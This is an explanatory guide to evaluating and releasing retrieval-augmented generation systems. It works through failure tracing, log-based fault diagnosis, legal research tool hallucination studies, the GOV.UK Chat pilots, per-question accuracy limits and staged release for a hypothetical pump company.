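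A replacement can also improve the answer for the wrong reason. For example, inserting a passage may push out a distractor, which would help regardless of what the new passage contains. *Tessera* (2026), which proposes a new way to store web pages for retrieval, checks for this by comparing the effect of inserting the chunk that contains the evidence with that of inserting an arbitrary chunk of similar length from the same page. The arbitrary chunk made no difference overall, while the evidence chunk outperformed it by 17 to 50 points, depending on the dataset. A tester who doubts a repair can run the same comparison.

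Correct input doesn't always help, either. The models in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) write notes on each document, classify any conflict between the documents, and then answer. For models trained to work in these steps, the effect of supplying both correct notes and correct labels was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. For models without that training, correct input lowered most scores, and groundedness fell by 0.24 when they received the correct conflict label. The pump company's replacements should therefore have the same format as the system's own output, so that the generator doesn't react to an unfamiliar layout.

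In an agentic system, the tester also has to replace the model's decisions. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) tests a retail system, RetailRAG, by supplying the correct data sources, plan, intermediate answers or evidence. With the correct evidence, the system answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, so reading was not the main difficulty. Supplying the plan or the intermediate answers usually helped more than supplying the data sources. For the pump company's question about Norwegian customers with a P-40 under warranty, the tester could similarly give the model the 24-month period and see whether it then finds the right installations.

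### A hundred failures

Tracing one failure gives the company something to fix, but to decide what to fix first, it can trace a random sample of 100 failures. Unanswerable questions need separate treatment because they have no gold passage to insert. The figures below are invented.

| Result of the tracing | Failures |
|---|---|
| Reference answer or label was wrong | 6 |
| Right in at least two of the five unchanged runs | 9 |
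| Repaired by corrected text | 21 |
| Repaired by better chunks | 14 |
| Repaired by the gold passages | 31 |
| Repaired by a new prompt | 8 |
| Not repaired | 11 |

Retrieval is the largest group, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The difference between parsing (21%) and chunking (14%) could easily be chance, so the company shouldn't conclude that parsing is the bigger problem. If the whole system fails on 24% of questions, perfect parsing would raise its accuracy by about 5 points (21% of 24), and a realistic improvement would raise it by less.

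One fault can also cause several failures. All 21 parsing failures might come from three badly scanned policies, which someone could correct in an afternoon. For retrieval, *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) offers a way to group failures automatically. It divides the number of chunks that two failed questions share by the number of different chunks retrieved across both, and counts the failures as one fault if the result is above 0.8. This rule is strict, since with ten chunks per question, at least nine have to match (9/11 = 0.82). It would group two wordings of the warranty question but would separate failures that have a common cause in different documents, such as a wrong date filter.

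After each fix, the company should rerun all its test questions, including those the system had answered correctly. Raising k might fix ten of the 31 retrieval failures but add enough distractors to make 15 correct answers wrong, and retesting only the failures would miss those 15.

### What public bug reports leave out

Chen and colleagues studied 654 configuration problems. In 86% of them, the system crashed, stopped with an error or ignored a setting. Only 11% involved poor answers, and 3% involved slowness or excessive use of resources. In a third of the problems, the cause and symptom were in different stages. Two thirds of the causes were in the first two stages, setting up the system and indexing the documents. Chen and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on detecting problems outside the search stages.

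That advice makes sense for developers who maintain the software, but much less for a company whose system already runs. The cases came from public reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A crash comes with an error message and stops the user from working, so people report it. A wrong warranty period looks like any other answer, and only someone who knows the right one will notice. Even then, reporting it properly may mean publishing a private document so others can reproduce the problem.

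Suppose ten systems together have 100 faults that cause crashes and 400 that cause wrong answers. If users report 60% of the first kind and 3% of the second, the public record will contain 60 crashes and 12 wrong answers. Crashes will make up 83% of the reports but only 20% of the faults.

The study's selection rules probably strengthened this effect. Chen and colleagues used only closed reports with enough evidence to infer the cause, and an occasional wrong answer is less likely to meet that standard than a crash. Silent errors may also be more likely to have their cause and symptom in different stages, because a wrong answer normally becomes visible only at the last stage, wherever it began.

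One of their cases shows how such an error arises. A user of a note-taking program chose a mode called "Active Note", expecting the model to read the whole note. The program instead searched the note and gave the model only the parts most similar to the query, so the answer was poor. The program didn't crash, but anyone who looked at the final prompt would have seen the fault.

Problems may also take longer to fix when the cause is far from the symptom. The median time was 161 hours when the two were at least two stages apart, and 65 hours otherwise. However, the researchers compared several cut-offs before choosing two stages, and found almost no correlation between distance and time overall. The hours are calendar time, so they include any weeks when nobody worked on the problem. The result is still a reason to keep better records. If each chunk is labelled with the parser, chunk settings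 and embedding model that produced it, a tester can see immediately if, say, half the archive was indexed with old settings.

### Finding faults from logs

Tracing 100 failures by hand could take several days, and it requires reference answers, which don't exist for the questions agents ask after launch. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the diagnosis without reference answers. Two of the team, Barnett and Kurniawan, also worked on the list of seven failure points.

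The tool RAGLog reads the records of a pipeline's calls to outside services and sorts them into five stages: rewriting, embedding, retrieval, reranking and generation. It uses simple rules to check for changes such as a name or date that disappeared when the system rewrote the question. A small embedding model measures the similarity between texts at different stages. A language model runs five more checks, one of which lists the facts needed for an answer and traces each through the pipeline. If a fact appears only in chunks that the reranker rejected, the reranker is probably at fault. Statistical models trained on labelled runs combine these measurements into a verdict for each stage.

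The researchers tested RAGLog on 1,500 runs from five open-source pipelines. At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs, and 202 of those still ended in a correct answer, in some cases presumably because the model had learned the answer in training. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs with a fault in a stage before the generator. Several stages can be faulty in the same run, so the earlier fault may not have caused every one of these errors.

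RAGLog found 78% of the faulty stages, and 68% of its alarms were right, for an F1 of 0.73. Claude Code and Codex, two general coding agents given the same logs, scored 0.58 and 0.52, mainly because they missed more than half of the faulty stages. For wrong answers with a faulty stage, the earliest stage that RAGLog flagged was the earliest faulty one 78% of the time. On a pipeline that RAGLog hadn't been trained on, its F1 fell to 0.67. The pump company should expect an F1 closer to 0.67, or lower, because all five pipelines used similar settings and public English datasets.

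At half a cent per run, checking 10,000 questions a month would cost about $50. RAGLog flagged 84% of the runs with a fault and 14% of those without one. If the company's system had faults as often as the test pipelines, about 4,000 of the 10,000 runs would raise an alarm, and some 860 of those alarms would be false. Nobody could read all 4,000 alarms, but a sudden increase in retrieval alarms after an update would be a useful warning.

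The team also deliberately introduced faults into the running pipelines, which is the reverse of the replacement test. The results show which faults a pipeline can tolerate.

| Fault introduced | Runs | Fault confirmed | Wrong answers among confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key name misspelled before embedding | 74 | 74 | 3 |
| Query cut in half before embedding | 76 | 76 | 16 |
| Evidence removed from the search results | 60 | 50 | 49 |
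| Evidence moved below the reranker's cut-off | 30 | 20 | 17 |
| Evidence placed among similar passages | 150 | 33 | 17 |

Misspelled names rarely did harm, but a confirmed loss of evidence almost always led to a wrong answer. The third column overstates how often the faults took effect, because the team preferred confirmed cases when selecting these runs from a larger set.

All these figures depend on labels from language models. Two models labeled each stage using the reference answer and evidence, and a third resolved disagreements, but people didn't check the labels for the test runs. RAGLog also doesn't cover agentic systems or anything that happens before a question is asked, so it can't detect that a parser dropped a strikethrough or that a chunk lost its heading. The seawater failure would probably appear as a retrieval fault, so finding causes in parsing and chunking still requires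 manual replacement.

### From diagnosis to repair

*RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) describes a program that starts from answers another tool has already scored. The paper divides failures into 23 types, each with a suggested repair. For example, the program suggests a reranker when search results are irrelevant and a larger k when a question needs several passages. A developer approves or rejects each suggestion, and the program can then rerun the affected questions with the change.

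The researchers tested it with 100 generated questions about 30 short documents on invented companies. Keyword search left 16 failures to repair, compared with 5 for embedding search and 6 for hybrid search. Adding a reranker improved all seven cases of irrelevant results. Raising k from 3 to 6 improved five of eight cases, left two unchanged and made one worse.

These results are encouraging but very limited. Only three of the 23 types appeared in the final lists of repairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about the other 20. The same small model, Mistral-7B, both wrote and scored the answers. Murugaraj and colleagues estimate that their tool reduces the number of decisions a developer has to make by 97%, but much of that reduction comes from filters that use reference answers to remove cases needing no repair. With keyword search, the filters cut the list from 68 cases to 16.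 Reference answers are available in a test before release but not for agents' everyday questions.

Rerunning only the affected questions also makes a repair look better than it is. Some of those answers were wrong by chance and would improve in a second run even without the repair, and the test can't detect whether the repair made previously correct answers worse. The pump company could use RECTIFY's categories to organize its 100 failures and then judge each repair on the full set of questions with repeated runs.

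### Equal accuracy, different faults

Tracing starts from wrong answers, so it can overlook a generator that guesses well. The RAT, the statistical model by von Däniken and colleagues, describes each answer by whether retrieval succeeded, whether the system abstained and whether the answer was correct. It then estimates how often the generator followed a simple policy, which is to answer correctly when it has the evidence and abstain when it doesn't:

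policy followed = retrieval fails × abstains then + retrieval succeeds × answers then × is right then

Each term is a probability. Von Däniken and colleagues applied the model to all 27 combinations of three retrievers, three generators and three datasets. The table shows the results for Natural Questions with embedding search, which found the marked evidence for 34.7% of the questions.

| Generator | Correct answers | Abstained when retrieval failed | Policy followed |
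|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3% | 51.3% | 49.6% |

The three are equally accurate, but the formula gives 0.653 × 0.513 + 0.347 × 0.940 × 0.494 ≈ 0.50 for Qwen3.5 and 0.653 × 0.039 + 0.347 × 0.993 × 0.402 ≈ 0.16 for Apertus. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first product. Apertus almost never abstained, so a company that chose it would give its agents many more wrong answers.

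The policy is stricter than some users would want because it counts a correct answer as a failure if the retriever didn't find the marked passage, even if another passage contained the same fact. Like the canary questions, it suits a private archive better than a general search tool.

The model can also help a company decide what to label. Since software can find most abstentions, people need to label only retrieval and correctness. In one experiment, von Däniken and colleagues started with 100 fully labelled answers and added retrieval labels, correctness labels or both. Retrieval labels did more than correctness labels to improve the estimate of how often the generator followed the policy, because they often make a correctness label unnecessary. If retrieval failed, for example, the generator followed the policy only if it abstained. Extra retrieval labels were almost useless for estimating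 accuracy, and correctness labels alone worked nearly as well as both kinds together.

The RAT covers only a retriever and a generator, and the three generators were small. It also must be fitted separately to each configuration, so a new pipeline needs new labels. The pump company already has half of these labels for its test questions, because it can use the gold evidence to check automatically whether retrieval succeeded. Questions from agents have no gold evidence, so someone would have to read the retrieved passages and decide whether they were enough.

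## Deciding on release and learning from use

The pump company has now tested every stage and repaired what it could, and it has to decide whether agents may use the system. Barnett and colleagues concluded that validating a RAG system is feasible only during operation, so they doubted that tests before release could settle this.

The performance of a retrieval-augmented generation system is hard to predict before release for several reasons. A new system usually lacks the questions and answers about its own documents that automatic evaluation needs. Users ask things that developers didn't foresee. Some systems, such as Cognitive Reviewer, index documents only when users upload them. The language model's performance may also change with each new version.

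The lack of test data is the weakest of these reasons. Writing test questions takes work, but the pump company can do it, and Barnett and colleagues themselves asked a system with no users 1,000 biomedical questions. Many faults also don't depend on who is asking. A garbled warranty table, or an exception separated from its rule, will cause wrong answers for anyone, and a tester can find both before launch.

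The other reasons are stronger, because no test can show in advance how often agents will ask about contracts, how they will phrase follow-up questions, or what next year's manuals will contain. But using a system validates it only if someone checks the answers, since agents can't report errors they don't recognize.

### Legal research tools

Commercial legal research is a good test of this dispute because vendors sold the products to lawyers before any outsider had measured their performance. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) examined three products that use retrieval. One was LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and the other two were from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers.

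The Stanford-led team registered 202 questions publicly in advance, so that nobody could suspect it of choosing questions the products had failed. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about a particular jurisdiction or period, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand in spring 2024 and graded the answers themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave no sources. On a sample of 48 answers, another grader agreed with the original grades 85% of the time (a kappa of 0.77).

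| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The margins of error for the last column are 5 to 7 points. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it seldom gave a full answer. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was 46% for Ask Practical Law AI, 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

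Many of the errors were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from one case as good law and cited the case that had overturned it, so a lawyer who only checked that the citation existed would have found nothing wrong. The causes differed between products. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%.

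The first version of the study, which Magesh and colleagues released in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's product because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. In a statement that infoDOCKET reproduced, the company objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into primary law, such as statutes and judgments. This objection was fair and probably explains most of the incomplete answers. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product, which hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

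Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy for the way customers used the product. It had tested the product on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. The company suggested that the study had included types of questions that the company rarely or never saw.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. They chose difficult questions to test vendors' claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations. But the mix of question types is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 42% and 90%. Hallucinations were also common on general research questions, and accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise, which are among the least typical. The rest of the gap may come from harder questions within each type, or from a looser definition of accuracy. The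 company did not include its questions or grading rules in its reply.

The case supports both sides of the dispute. Only the vendor knew what customers were asking, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But testing with 202 questions written in advance revealed errors that months of use had not made public. According to Thomson Reuters, customers who tried the product before release were very positive even when they found inaccuracies, so their enthusiasm was a poor measure of accuracy.

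The closest thing to a later retest, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covers different products. It put 200 US legal research questions to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, and to lawyers working without AI. The four products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025). The market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to overstate how well these products perform.

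The 2024 rates are therefore out of date for LexisNexis and Westlaw, and the 2025 test doesn't replace them. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that LexisNexis has since stopped promising "hallucination-free" citations and now speaks of reducing hallucinations. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product, though one case can't establish how common such errors are.

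### GOV.UK Chat before and after its pilots

The UK's Government Digital Service has published results from several stages of GOV.UK Chat, a RAG system that answers questions from official guidance. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, in which colleagues tried to break the system, and a trial with a dozen users. Later stages involved larger groups, and the figures for those stages come from *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

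| Stage | Users | Questions | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not published | Accuracy was too low, and some users trusted the answers too much. |
| Website pilot | 10,136 | 23,838 | Some users got no answer because of how they phrased the question. |
| App pilot, four weeks | 641 | 2,670 | The service had improved enough for a wider release. |
| Quiet launch, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 | Performance matched the recent pilot. |

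Some of these findings required real users. People dismissed warnings about errors because they trusted the government's name, which no set of test questions would have revealed. The developers also taught the system to ask for clarification after they saw how people phrased ambiguous questions. But they could have learned beforehand, simply by measuring page lengths, that some pages were too long for the model, a problem they found in the first pilot.

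Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. The two figures may not come from comparable questions, so the true improvement could be larger or smaller. The system now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

An outside test suggests that the average may hide lower accuracy on tax. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people with tax problems, asked the system common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports accuracy below 90% but gives no exact rate, and the sample was small. When asked about giving a house to a sister, the system replied that no capital gains tax would arise, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. Tax was also one of the subjects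 users asked about most after the quiet launch.

The system also told someone with a pension of £33,000 that they didn't have to repay their winter fuel payment. This is true only if their total income stays below £35,000. The system suggested checking the threshold, but only after an unqualified "No". An evaluation could count this answer as mostly right, though the answer might mislead anyone who reads only the first line. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the system doesn't search the tax authority's detailed manuals, so some answers may be missing from its corpus.

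### Setting a limit for each type of question

To avoid the same problem, the pump company can set a minimum accuracy for each type of question. It should do this before the final test, so that nobody can adjust the minimums to fit the results. The threshold for answering, x / (x + 1) for a penalty of x, is a starting point. A penalty of 3 gives a minimum of 75%, and a penalty of 19 gives 95%.

The measured accuracy may be above the limit by luck, so the company should compare the limit with the lower confidence bound. The usual margin of error works badly for this when accuracy is high. After 50 right answers out of 50, for example, it would be zero. The Wilson formula avoids the problem. For an accuracy of a over n answers:

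lower bound = (a + z² / 2n − z × √(a × (1 − a) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

With z set to 1.645, a system whose true accuracy equals the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. If many questions are about the same documents, n should be the effective number of questions.

The figures in this table are invented. They leave out abstentions, which the company would report separately.

| Type of question | Share of answers | Right answers in test | Accuracy | Lower bound | Limit | Decision |
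|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 50% | 192 of 200 | 96% | 93% | 75% | Release |
| Maintenance | 20% | 138 of 150 | 92% | 88% | 80% | Release |
| Prices | 15% | 80 of 100 | 80% | 73% | 83% | Restrict the scope |
| Warranties | 10% | 139 of 150 | 93% | 88% | 90% | Human review |
| Contracts | 5% | 36 of 60 | 60% | 49% | 95% | Refuse |

The average accuracy, weighted by use, is 91%, which would pass a single limit of 85% or even 90%. Yet two in five contract answers are wrong. At 10,000 answers a month, contracts would account for 200 wrong answers, as many as specifications, which have ten times the volume. Under the company's penalties, each contract error also counts as more than six times as harmful as a specification error.

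Restricting the scope makes sense when the errors have a common source. If 16 of the 20 wrong prices came from old price lists, the company could remove those lists from the index, so that the system answers only from the current list, and test again with new questions.

Warranty answers pass on measured accuracy but not on the lower bound. They would pass with about 345 test answers at the same accuracy, so the company could write about 200 more questions. Until then, a senior agent could check each warranty answer against the policy before a customer sees it. The company should also test the reviewers by mixing in some answers it knows are wrong, because people may approve a fluent answer without opening the source.

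Having a person review the system's drafts would save little time on questions about contracts. When 40% of the drafts are wrong, the reviewer has to read the contract anyway, so it is better for the system to refuse these questions and give the name of someone who can help.

Refusing a type of question requires software that recognizes it. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a router, a step in which the model classifies each question and chooses how to respond. The pump company would have to test its router too. If the router missed 10% of contract questions, 50 a month would still get an answer, and about 20 of those answers would be wrong. A router also can't reliably recognize questions that the archive doesn't answer. The company therefore needs a separate minimum for how often the system abstains on these questions, and should delay the whole release if the system falls short.

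### Releasing in stages

Before agents see any of its answers, the system can run in the background. Agents work as usual while software sends a copy of each question to the system and stores its answer. Reviewers then compare a random sample of, say, 300 answers with what the agents told customers. When the two disagree, the reviewers check the documents, since the agent may have been wrong.

This stage tests the system on real questions without putting customers at risk, which addresses one of the main objections to testing before release. But because agents can't see the answers, it can't show what follow-up questions they would ask, or whether they would misread caveats or rely on the system too much. A small pilot in which agents see the answers can reveal this. Twenty agents asking 15 questions a day would produce 6,000 questions in 20 working days. The group should include both new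 and experienced agents, because they will notice different errors.

The company should decide in advance what would make it continue, pause or go back. For example, it could require every type of question it has released to stay above its limit, and stop the pilot if the system shows anyone a contract they aren't allowed to see. It also has to keep the previous configuration and index so it can switch back quickly. When the company changes something important between stages, a smaller pilot may be enough for the next stage. The app pilot of GOV.UK Chat had about a sixteenth as many users as the website pilot before it, and concentrated on the parts the developers had changed since.

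User satisfaction is worth measuring, but it can't replace measuring accuracy. Nearly 70% of surveyed users found GOV.UK Chat useful in 2023, when experts judged its accuracy too low for a government site. In the later app survey the figure was 73%, although measured accuracy had improved much more. The surveys had only 157 and apparently 45 responses, so the figures could easily differ by chance.

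If the pilot goes well, the company can extend the system to one office or region at a time. Customers should get access last, and only after a new test with their own questions, because the results for agents may not apply to them.

### What to record and review

When an agent reports a wrong answer, the company needs enough information to trace it. Akkiraju, Xu and colleagues (2024) built three chatbots at NVIDIA and describe in *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots* what developers need to investigate failures. For a retrieval failure, developers need the stored chunks with their metadata, the rewritten question, and the retrieved chunks in ranked order. For a generation failure, they need the final prompt. The pump company should also record the original question, the answer and its citations, the user's permissions, and the version of every component.

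DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the UK science and technology department's official record for the system of that name, is a useful example. It lists the exact versions of the language model and embedding model, and states that the system keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months. Logs can contain personal data. GOV.UK Chat rejects questions that contain an email address, phone number or card number. The pump company's agents may need to mention a customer, though, so the company should limit who can read the logs and for how long.

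Reviewers need a random sample to estimate accuracy and a separate, targeted sample to find faults. The targeted sample can include complaints, abstentions, answers with low predicted quality, and subjects where errors would be serious. Suppose reviewers find 14 wrong answers in 200 random ones and 60 in 200 targeted ones. The system's estimated error rate, based on the random sample alone, is 7%, give or take 3.5 points. Combining the samples would give 18.5%, which is too high for the system as a whole and too low for the targeted answers.

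A monthly sample of 200 is too small to catch every decline. If the error rate doubled from 7% to 14%, a comparison of two months would detect the change only about 63% of the time. Automatic measures cover every answer and may reveal a sudden fault sooner. The company can monitor, for example, the share of abstentions, the share of answers without a citation, and how often agents immediately rephrase a question. These measures don't show whether answers are wrong, but an abrupt change is a good reason to review more answers.

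The company can turn each confirmed failure into a test question by removing personal details, writing the correct answer, marking the gold evidence and recording which stage failed. It should keep these questions in a separate set and run them after every change. Adding them to the main test would make the system look worse than it is, because the company chose them for having failed. It should also write a few related questions about other pumps and documents, since a fix may work only for the original wording. For this reason, the Government Digital Service rules out fixes aimed at specific questions, as its system covers too many subjects for that approach.

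### Changes that require retesting

A test result applies to one configuration and one state of the archive. The table lists common changes and what the company should check after each.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The generator abstains less often or handles conflicting passages differently. | All answers, with new human labels to check the judge |
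| Embedding model | The ranking of every chunk may change. | Retrieval and answers, after indexing the whole archive again |
| Parser | Tables, headings and chunk boundaries change. | Parsed text and evidence within chunks, then retrieval and answers |
| Prompt | The system refuses answerable questions or drops its citations. | Answers, including those to unanswerable questions |
| Permissions | Agents see forbidden documents or can't find permitted ones. | Searches from several accounts |
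| Large document update | Old versions or new distractors outrank the right passage. | Retrieval and answers, after correcting outdated reference answers |

The last row is easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed. Sayyad (2026), in *Companies can build RAG in days*, warns that a search that works well with 10,000 documents can behave very differently as the collection grows. Buying another pump maker and adding its manuals would therefore require a new test, even if every setting stayed the same.

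Some changes happen without notice. Magesh and colleagues saw the answers from Lexis+ AI change during their study and couldn't tell whether the cause was a change to the model or something else. The pump company should use fixed model versions where its provider offers them, and ask the vendor of any finished product to announce updates.

The company can't run a full test after every small edit, either. GOV.UK Chat, for example, searches about 100,000 pages that change daily. A practical compromise is to run the same 100 questions every night and compare the results with the previous ones. If ten answers change, nine from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. A nightly test with that threshold could still raise a false alarm every couple of months, so the company should first rerun the ten questions. If the new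 errors persist, it can switch back to the previous configuration while someone traces the cause.
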